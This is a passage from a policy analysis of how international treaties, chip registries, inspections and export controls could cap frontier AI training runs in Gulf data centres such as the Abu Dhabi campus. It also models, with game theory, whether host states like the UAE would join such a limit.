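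The draft requires a separate report for training runs, including all the code and data. Operators might also have to declare what their chips are doing. The draft makes each state responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction" but does not define jurisdiction, so if OpenAI started a run in the UAE, the UAE and the United States could each claim that the other had the duty to report it.

Scher and colleagues deal with this problem more clearly in their rules on research. The draft restricts research that would make training much more efficient or let developers train outside monitored sites. No state may assist banned research, including by hosting it or providing chips. In their example, a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible. The same wording would improve the rules on training runs.

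#### Who inspects it

US and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and give written approval for each training run above 10^22 FLOP, and either country's inspectors could refuse. The Singaporean developer would therefore need Chinese permission to train a modest model in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI would have to accept Chinese officials at a site that holds its weights. The draft limits what inspectors may see and remove, but Washington has spent years pressing G42 to keep Chinese technology out, so this may be the hardest provision for the US to accept.

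The UAE would have to open a suspected hidden site to inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. The United States could therefore block a surprise inspection of an American-run site in Abu Dhabi, while the UAE would have no vote.

#### Who answers for a breach

If OpenAI carried out an illegal training run in the UAE, both the UAE, as host, and the United States, as the developer's home state, would on paper have failed to prevent it. In practice, the UAE would be more likely to face a finding, because the United States could veto one against itself. The council could demand extra monitoring, make a state give up chips, or call for sanctions.

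The complaints procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself. In that time, the cluster could perform 1.9x10^26 FLOP, so the treaty would depend on the inspectors already on site. The technical body could order a run to pause, and the American operators would probably be the ones to carry out the order.

#### How the draft treats holdouts

States outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, but they could rent monitored chips in member states. If a holdout seemed to be developing superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. These are meant as a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy, and the council would review them afterward.

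If the UAE stayed out, China could in principle sabotage a cluster full of American equipment, and the United States would have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack. Washington seems unlikely to sign this without an exception for its partners. If the UAE joined and later left, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that year.

### Approval at home, and chips only for certified states

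Belfield would allow frontier training under a system modeled on the division of labor in nuclear policy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes exports depend on IAEA safeguards. National regulators would require developers to notify them before training runs above about 10^26 FLOP, and might later require approval. The threshold would rise over time. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries apply them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips.

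For the Abu Dhabi cluster, OpenAI would notify the US government, and the Emirati developer would notify a UAE regulator, which does not yet exist. Belfield also wants large foreign cloud jobs reported to the US government, but only those in data centers that US companies own. Jobs on a cluster owned by G42 would not have to be reported, even if Oracle ran the cluster. Extending the requirement to data centers that US companies operate would cover the Singaporean customer.

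The UAE would admit the agency's inspectors, though perhaps not for many years. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

A company that broke the rules would answer to its regulator. If the UAE tolerated the breach, the country would lose access to new chips until it complied. Belfield says the UAE and Saudi Arabia, both large importers, might resent such a condition because they lack effective rules for frontier AI. Both countries still lack such rules, and the July 2026 export rule has since let the UAE's main buyers get their chips without requiring them.

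The last institution he describes is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and large companies would do frontier training runs at secure sites. The allies he lists are democracies in Europe, East Asia and elsewhere, and include no Gulf state. If this project took over all frontier training, Abu Dhabi would be left with inference and smaller models.

### Certifying the country

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Their proposal is modelled on international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, which set standards that national authorities enforce. Belfield contrasts it with the agency he proposes, which would monitor individual companies and clusters, though he considers the difference one of degree.

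The owner, operators and customers of the Abu Dhabi cluster would then report to an Emirati regulator. The regulator would send the inspectors, and the international organization would judge whether it did so properly. If the regulator failed, the UAE as a whole could lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that certified states could then refuse to import goods made with AI from the UAE, or refuse to sell it chips.

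The UAE has experienced this kind of pressure. In 2022, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring, and removed it two years later after reforms. But an assessor of money laundering controls can look at thousands of cases, because banks deal with the problem every day, while a regulator of frontier training might handle two or three runs a year. If one of those runs belonged to G42, an assessor would have little evidence of whether Emirati officials had examined it properly.

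| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22 | Notice, and later perhaps approval, above about 10^26 | Common standards in national law |
| Who declares the Abu Dhabi cluster | The UAE | Companies, to national regulators | Companies, to the UAE |
| Who inspects | US and Chinese officials, with a technical body | National regulators, later an international agency | The UAE, under international review |
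| Who answers for a breach | The UAE and the developer's home state | The company, then the UAE if it tolerates the breach | The UAE |
| Holdouts | No chips; force as a last resort | No advanced chips | No certificate; possible trade limits |

If a host country's regulators also help run its main developer, the first two proposals offer more protection, because outsiders would eventually see the site themselves.

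### Counting the chips

All these proposals depend on knowing where the chips are. The simplest way is a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and puts registries in its second-best category, "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no new science.

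A registry would work as well for an underground site as for any other, since it records the chips before they arrive. But it could lose track of chips that leave official channels, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Missing chips matter more when the training limit is lower. If 2% of the Abu Dhabi cluster's chips disappeared from the register, those 10,000 GB300s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 32 hours, but they would need more than four months to reach 10^26.

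### Power and satellite observation

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need substations and transmission lines and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be very difficult to find.

These numbers fit a limit near the frontier much better than a low one:

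| Capacity in H100s | Power with GB300 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 79 MW | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 8 MW | 3 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 0.8 MW | 33 days | 9 years |

The training times assume 35% utilization. A site that intelligence agencies might miss could exceed the draft treaty's cap in a month, but it would be useless for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips also make such sites harder to find, because 10,000 H100s would draw about 17 megawatts and GB300s do the same work with less than half that power.

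Power use alone does not show what a site is for. The taxonomy rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection but notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look like AI training. No published study has measured how often the method raises a false alarm. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned them into secret data centers. The UAE has several large industrial sites of this kind.

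If the UAE moves part of its campus underground or into mountains, satellite images will still show the excavation, the power supply and the heat. Burying the power lines would do little to hide the site, because digging the trenches is slow and also visible. But analysts could no longer estimate how many chips are inside by counting buildings and cooling units. Electricity meter readings would then be better evidence, and state-backed companies would hold most of them.

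### Inspection on site

Inspection has the taxonomy's highest readiness rating because inspectors need no new technology to enter a data center and count the hardware. It does require enough inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, which gives an idea of the staffing involved.

The draft treaty conflicts directly with the UAE's plan to disperse the campus. It bars states from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes impractical, and it lets the technical body order them to consolidate. One reason is that a few large sites are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty. After Iran's attacks, the UAE wants to spread out its data centers to reduce that same vulnerability.

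A compromise seems possible for eight 500-megawatt sites, since inspectors could staff all of them, but it would be much harder for hundreds of small ones. An underground site with only one or two entrances might even be easier to guard than an ordinary one, although inspectors would still have to check for other entrances.

The UAE would also have to hand over a list of the sites' exact locations. The technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. A leak of that list could be dangerous for a country whose data centers have come under missile attack.

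Military sites are the weakest point. The draft lets sensitive facilities have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners, which is sensible because few armed forces would agree otherwise. Suppose the Emirati armed forces had a 50-megawatt data center inside a mountain and let inspectors read only the electricity meter. With 25,000 GB300s, the site could reach 10^26 FLOP in 53 days, and the meter would not show whether it was training a model or analyzing drone footage. Scher and colleagues hope that whistleblowers would fill such gaps, and their draft offers them asylum. Whistleblowing might work in a project with hundreds of staff, but it is a poor substitute for giving inspectors access.

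### Checks built into the chips

Chips that reported their own use would reduce the need for visits. The taxonomy finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed:

| Check | Readiness | Effect of underground, dispersed or military sites |
|---|---|---|
| Location, from the time a chip takes to answer a signal | Near-term in software | Works underground; may miss short moves; a military host could block it |
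| Counting a chip's operations | Needs research and development | Works anywhere if the host allows the readings out |
| Off-switch that needs regular permission | Needs research and development | Works anywhere, but armed forces would probably refuse it |
| Joint approval by several governments before a run | Speculative | Same |

Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A network of several dozen servers would send signals to the chips and time the replies. Setting it up and running it for several years might cost less than $1 million. The method could show that a chip was no longer in the Gulf, but it might not detect a move from Abu Dhabi to a mountain 200 kilometers away, because the added distance would delay the reply by only about two thousandths of a second.

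Counting operations would be more useful because it would show directly whether a run had passed a limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and a dishonest owner could interfere with them. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. If work began in January 2027, enough data centers would have them by mid-2032 at the earliest.

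Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips. Even so, the first full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi could be running before any retrofit was ready.

A cruder method that may be more practical is for inspectors to let a site keep only cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. This would suit a cluster that mainly serves users, as most public statements about Stargate UAE suggest it will. But according to the taxonomy, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Slow cables would therefore obstruct a frontier training run today but might not in a few years.

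American operators could also help detect training without new hardware. Software can recognize training from a data center's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Oracle could run such a check on its customers in Abu Dhabi, unless the Emirati owner replaced it with a local operator.

### Whether building abroad makes a limit harder

The argument that offshore data centers undermine international limits has three steps, some stronger than others: more states must agree to the limits, developers gain a place to avoid them, and the exporter loses control over chips once it has delivered them.

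#### More states must agree

If all frontier training took place in the United States and China, those two governments could limit it. Once the Gulf states have gigawatt clusters, they must agree as well. Each new host also has commitments to others that could conflict with a treaty. Saudi Arabia, for instance, could not easily admit treaty inspectors to a data hub if it had promised another government to keep outsiders out.

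Proponents of these limits argue that few countries can host a frontier training run. In 2024, Belfield projected that the largest run of 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus. There are even fewer suppliers, as many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. Belfield concludes that a chip agreement needs the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Scher and colleagues similarly expect most states to follow if the United States and China lead.

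The reply is convincing for a limit around 10^26 FLOP, where adding two or three Gulf states to the negotiations is more a nuisance than an obstacle. It fails for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because any country with a thousand modern chips could break that. Dozens of countries would have to join such a cap even if the Gulf had no giant clusters, so they are not the main problem there.

#### A refuge for runs banned at home

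Belfield compares a country that hosted unregulated training to a tax haven, because developers that could not get approval at home would rent chips there. Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2024 that Gulf states could also train models themselves and send them to China without moving any chips.

The reply is strong for American developers, because the United States could hold OpenAI to the limit wherever it trained. A country offering an escape from the limit would have to give OpenAI enough to justify moving the company out of the United States.

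The Emirati developer and foreign customers from states outside the agreement could escape the limits more easily. No home government would stop them, so the decision would fall to the host. A host that wanted to keep receiving chips would have good reason to turn them away, but it might give in if the customer were its own state-backed company.

#### Lost leverage over installed chips

This is the strongest step. The usual reply, which Belfield shares, is that a company without new chips soon falls behind its competitors.

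That is true while the competitors keep advancing. An effective international limit would stop them, so old chips would keep their value. Suppose the UAE left an agreement after the full gigawatt was running and received no more chips. Over the next three years, the cluster could still perform about 4x10^28 FLOP, enough for some 80 runs the size of Grok 4's. Without a limit, the cluster would be too small for frontier training by the end of that period, but with one it might be the most powerful training cluster in the world operating outside the rules.

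Concentrated supply therefore works well for preventing new refuges but not for closing existing ones. It may also become less effective, because Belfield's plan would probably exclude China, and a host that lost American chips could turn to Chinese ones, which are worse but improving. The treaty draft avoids this problem by making China a founding member.

Inspectors and off-switches could restore some control over installed chips, but off-switches do not exist yet, and inspectors can stay only while the host allows it. The American operators could shut down the cluster on Washington's orders, unless Emirati staff had learned to run it without them. In that case, the remaining options would be sanctions or force.

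#### When a foreign site could help

Building abroad could also make an agreement easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues mention moving important clusters to third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty, so the United States and China would each have something to lose by withdrawing. Both would have to trust the host country, and it would have to be able to resist pressure from either. Abu Dhabi has ties to both powers, but China would hardly consider it neutral while American troops are stationed next to the site.

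## Whether a host country gains more by joining a limit or staying out

A government that hosts large data centers will join an international limit on training only if it expects to gain more by joining than by staying out. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, staying out probably looks better today. The United States could penalize that choice by withholding chips, but it rejects international limits itself. But the Gulf states' position could change. In recent years, the UAE has adopted outside rules on money laundering and tax when it had little to gain by refusing.

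### What joining offers

The main attraction of joining a limit is a secure supply of chips. The Gulf states cannot make advanced chips, and almost all of the UAE's access depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM.

Abu Dhabi has already made concessions for this access. To reassure Washington, G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies and began checking business partners against a US screening list. Chavez writes that these steps went beyond what its agreement with Microsoft required. Microsoft invested in April 2024, and in September the US government approved advanced chips for a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE. These concessions were smaller than giving up frontier training would be, but they show that G42 will accept conditions to get chips it does not yet have.

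Security ties have mattered more since Iran attacked the UAE. On November 15, 2026, the country signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led promise to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illicit transfer (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The reported terms do not cover model safety. If Washington supported a limit on training, it could make that limit part of the same partnership.

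A member might also get a say in where the threshold is set and what inspectors may see. How much this is worth depends on the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would at first give the UAE no vote on the treaty's Executive Council.

Finally, a limit could reduce the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. But the UAE would get most of this benefit without joining, as long as other countries joined. Economists call this free riding. The UAE's participation might, however, be the only way to prevent a catastrophe that starts in one of its own data centers.

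### What staying out offers

A host outside the limit could rent chips to developers who could not get approval at home. Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, argues the UAE can export intelligence instead of energy. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centers, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 planned, according to industry figures in EnterpriseAM. Governments with so much new capacity to fill would find it hard to turn customers away.

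Some of those customers might move to a neighboring country. If the UAE joined and Saudi Arabia did not, Humain could offer them chips in Riyadh. Yasir Atalan, of the CSIS Futures Lab in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states will need to treat their AI investments as a shared regional project. If they also negotiated together, neither would have to worry about losing business to the other.

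Staying out can also improve a host's bargaining position. Transformer points out that a country with a lot of computing on its territory has more influence over AI policy, including safety rules and who may use the chips. The UAE could ask for guaranteed chip deliveries or money in return for joining. This works only while the other members need the UAE, because they could also go ahead without it and restrict its chip supply.

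The last benefit of staying out is the freedom to build its own models. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE president, said in October that a country that cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the UAE uses the best closed models while building open ones. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop that work at its current scale. A cap of 10^26 would allow models 20 times larger than the largest Gulf models so far.

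### What Gulf governments have signed and said

Both countries have supported general statements about AI safety. Their record on more specific texts is mixed:

| Text | What it asks for | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | A report on the problem | Abstained | Abstained | In favor |
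| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Mandatory testing before release; study of an international institution | Signed | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Common evaluations; ways to shut models down, including during training | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Did not sign |
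| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of AI technology from theft | Signed | Not named as a participant | Signed |

None of these texts would cap or pause training. The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to a treaty. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The UAE's foreign minister signed it, which suggests that Abu Dhabi does not object to international verification in principle.

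The Paris text is more specific about training. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. OpenAI signed, so its promise should cover a training run in Abu Dhabi even though the UAE is not listed as a signatory. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments.

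Bahrain was the only Gulf state on that list. The UAE signed a different text in Paris, the Children First Declaration, which aims to protect minors from untested models, according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026). Other governments have joined since, and by a summit in Barbados in late November, 32 states had signed the September call and 17 had endorsed the Paris text, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Saudi Arabia may be among the later signatories.

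Emirati officials are more open to testing than to limits. Al Bannai said that "nobody is going to slow down" and that governments should therefore build independent ways to test models. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, said of the debate about slowing AI, "That train has left the station." Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he still wants governments to set a firm deadline for global rules, starting with autonomous weapons. He warned that a country that signs such an agreement is at a disadvantage if its adversary does not. The same reasoning would apply to a limit on training.

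Christou (2026) reports in *'Minimise catastrophes'* that Al Olama wants the major powers to reach a consensus on AI in destructive systems. At a UN meeting in July, he said access to technology and infrastructure should have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). An agreement that guaranteed chips for permitted uses would therefore appeal to him more than one that only prohibited large training runs.

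Saudi officials have used similar language. Saudi Arabia's AI chief called for practical steps at a UNESCO forum (Hassan 2026, *'Turn shared principles into action,' Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). At the same forum, an adviser at Riyadh's AI ethics center said the answer to rapid progress was faster governance, not slower innovation (Arab News, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*). A Saudi envoy later told the UN Security Council that the capabilities, limits and risks of AI systems should be disclosed (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*). That position could support reporting on large training runs, but the envoy did not propose capping them.

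No government is currently asking host countries to accept a limit. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Barbados, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. His technology envoy said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The Emirati minister at the summit spoke mainly about language, education and cultural heritage, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

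### A small model of the choice

Suppose that unrestricted computing is worth R to the host each year. Joining a limit costs it a share c of that value, because it has to turn some training away. Staying out brings in extra business, S, from developers who cannot train in member countries. But there is also a chance, p, that staying out costs the host everything, for example because the exporter stops selling it chips and orders its companies to leave. The host joins if:

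(1 - c)R ≥ (1 - p)(R + S)

With R = 10, c = 0.3 and S = 5, joining is worth 7 and staying out is worth 15(1 - p). The host joins only if the chance p is at least 8/15, or about 0.53. If the other members pay it 2 for joining, the value of joining rises to 9 and the minimum p falls to 0.40.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also assumes that the host cares only about the average result. A government that especially fears a total loss would join at a lower p.

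The UAE could also lose military support in the same break with Washington. If that support were worth another 10, the UAE would join once p reached 0.32. A country under missile attack could easily value military support more highly than its data centers.

#### What installed chips change

The model so far assumes that a cut-off leaves the host with nothing, but chips already in the country keep working. Let k be the share of the host's business that survives. Staying out is then worth:

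(R + S)(1 - p(1 - k))

This means dividing the required chance by 1 - k:

| Share of business that survives a cut-off | Chance needed without a payment | Chance needed with a payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| A quarter | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Half | No chance is high enough | 0.80 |

In the last row, even if a cut-off were certain, the host would get 7.5 by staying out, more than the 7 it would get by joining. Threats alone would not persuade it to join, but a payment still could.

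The surviving share would be low for a cluster that Oracle and OpenAI could shut down from abroad, and higher for one that G42 operated itself. The share would also fall over time because the host could not replace broken chips.

By this measure, Saudi Arabia should be easier to persuade than the UAE, because it has fewer large clusters under construction and the US government can revoke its license. The UAE has signed more of the recent declarations, but it may soon have more chips that would keep working after a cut-off.

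### Agreements that nobody can enforce from above

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a country to keep its promises, so he asked which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

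In his model, an agreement that could achieve a great deal often keeps only a few members, because each country prefers to let the others bear the cost. Limits on compute have a further problem, because as more countries join, more customers turn to the remaining outsiders, and S grows for each of them.

Barrett later explained how the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, overcame the problem. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990, they also agreed to create a fund to help developing countries with their costs, and China and India then joined. In the model's terms, the trade restrictions raised p and the fund provided the payment.

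A chip agreement could have stronger trade restrictions than the Montreal Protocol, because the Gulf states have no good alternative supplier. But members would have to apply the restrictions before the host had bought its chips, because a data center does not need regular deliveries as factories that used ozone-damaging chemicals did.

Barrett also stresses that a threat must be credible, meaning that the countries making it would want to carry it out. Cutting off the UAE would hurt US companies too, so Emirati officials might doubt the threat. If they thought Washington would carry it out only half the time, p could not exceed 0.5. With the numbers above, the UAE would then stay out even before counting any installed chips.

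### The money laundering list

The UAE faced a version of this choice over money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) published a critical evaluation of the country's controls in April 2020 and put the country on its grey list on March 4, 2022. The list carries no formal sanctions, but foreign banks may ask more questions or charge more when they deal with a listed country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

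The UAE began changing its rules before it was listed. In 2020, it required companies to disclose their real owners. In 2021, it amended its money laundering law and created an office to coordinate the work of agencies.

FATF still listed the UAE because it wanted results as well as laws. Its action plan called for more investigations and prosecutions, more requests to other countries for legal help, and better action against people who evaded sanctions. The UAE did enough to leave the list on February 23, 2024, almost two years after it was listed and nearly four years after the evaluation. The EU kept it on a separate list of high-risk countries until 2025.

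The UAE reformed even though the predicted loss of money is hard to see. Foreign direct investment there rose in both 2022 and 2023, according to UN figures. It might have risen more without the listing, but as a financial center the UAE probably also cared about its reputation. A host may therefore respond to pressure far milder than the total loss in the model. The UAE also complied without having its own seat in FATF, so having a say in the rules may matter less than its officials would like.

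Thousands of foreign banks can act on a FATF listing without needing a political decision, whereas pressure over chips would come mainly from the US government, which could drop it in return for something else. A government that catches money launderers can also continue to host honest banks, but one that enforced a strict limit on training might have to reject some of its largest legitimate customers.

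Timing is another difficulty. Taking four years to improve controls was acceptable for a permanent flow of money, but it is too slow for a large training run, which can finish in weeks.

### The 15% minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 countries, including the UAE, agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The UAE had no general federal tax on corporate profits at the time, and low taxes had helped it attract companies.

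The agreement left countries with little to gain by refusing to join. Suppose a French company earned $100 million in the UAE and paid 9%, the Emirati rate since June 2023. France could collect the $6 million needed to reach the 15% minimum. The UAE would give up that revenue by keeping its tax low, and the company would be no better off.

The government changed the law accordingly. In December 2024, just over three years after the agreement, it announced a top-up tax that brings the tax rate on large multinationals up to 15% for financial years starting in 2025 or later. Enforcement is harder to judge, because the first returns are generally not due until mid-2027.

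FATF raised the penalty for staying out, while the tax agreement mostly removed the reward for it. In the compute model, setting S to zero reduces the required chance of a total loss from 0.53 to 0.30, a larger effect than the payment of 2 has.

For training, the equivalent of the French tax would be a US law that limited OpenAI's training wherever it took place. The UAE would then gain nothing by offering to host a run that the law forbade. For a Singaporean customer, Singapore would have to impose the limit. No other government could easily impose one on G42, because the UAE is both its home country and the host.

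A tax authority can also correct a mistake years later by sending a bill, but a regulator that discovers a forbidden training run a year late cannot undo it, especially if the developer has already published the weights.

The tax agreement also shows what can happen when the United States rejects an international rule. Donald Trump declared in January 2025 that the deal had no force in the United States. A year later, the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based groups from the rules that let other governments collect the missing tax. The UAE could now reduce its tax on American companies without France collecting the difference, but it appears to have kept its 15% rate. The UAE has a reason to keep the tax whatever the United States does, because the tax brings in revenue, which a limit on training would not.

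### When a host would probably join

Conditions for an agreement would be best if the United States joined, the threshold were high and the limit started early. If the United States joined and applied the limit to its own companies abroad, most of the diverted business would disappear. If the limit affected only the largest training runs, a host that mainly served users would lose little. With S = 1 and c = 0.1, the host would join if p were at least 0.18.

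Starting early matters because of the installed chips. The US government will have an opportunity to seek a limit in April 2027, when G42's current approval expires and the full first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is probably still unfinished, but it would have to want one by then. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be more likely to join a limit together than separately.

Members could make the offer more attractive without paying cash. They could guarantee the Gulf states chips for inference and approved training, or give them seats on the body that sets the threshold. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips for countries that lack computing power. Some of those chips could be in Gulf data centers, which would give the hosts new business within the limit.

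The exporter, the United States, is currently the main obstacle to a limit. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the country would reject any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the next day that rapid progress was no reason to restrict development through new global institutions. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* ("The 'group chat' of the world's powerful"), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the countries pushing hardest for safeguards mostly use AI rather than develop it.

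If other countries created a limit without the United States, it would not press the host to join, and p would be close to zero. S would probably also be small, since a developer turned away in Europe could train in Texas. Joining would then be worth 7 to the host and staying out 10, so the host would need a payment of at least 3 to join, which is the full cost of the limit to the host.

The other members might replace part of that payment with access to their markets. For example, the EU could refuse to admit models trained outside the limit. This would influence a Gulf developer with European customers, but not one that used its models only at home. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Declaration, make essential equipment for chip factories and could in theory use it to restrict the supply of chips. But American companies would be among the first to suffer, and Washington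 would strongly resist.

Joining such an agreement could even reduce the UAE's supply of chips if the White House saw it as a threat to American companies. G42's approval is up for renewal in April, so the UAE has a good reason to avoid that dispute. It can continue to support independent testing and a possible international institution, neither of which yet requires it to turn away a customer.
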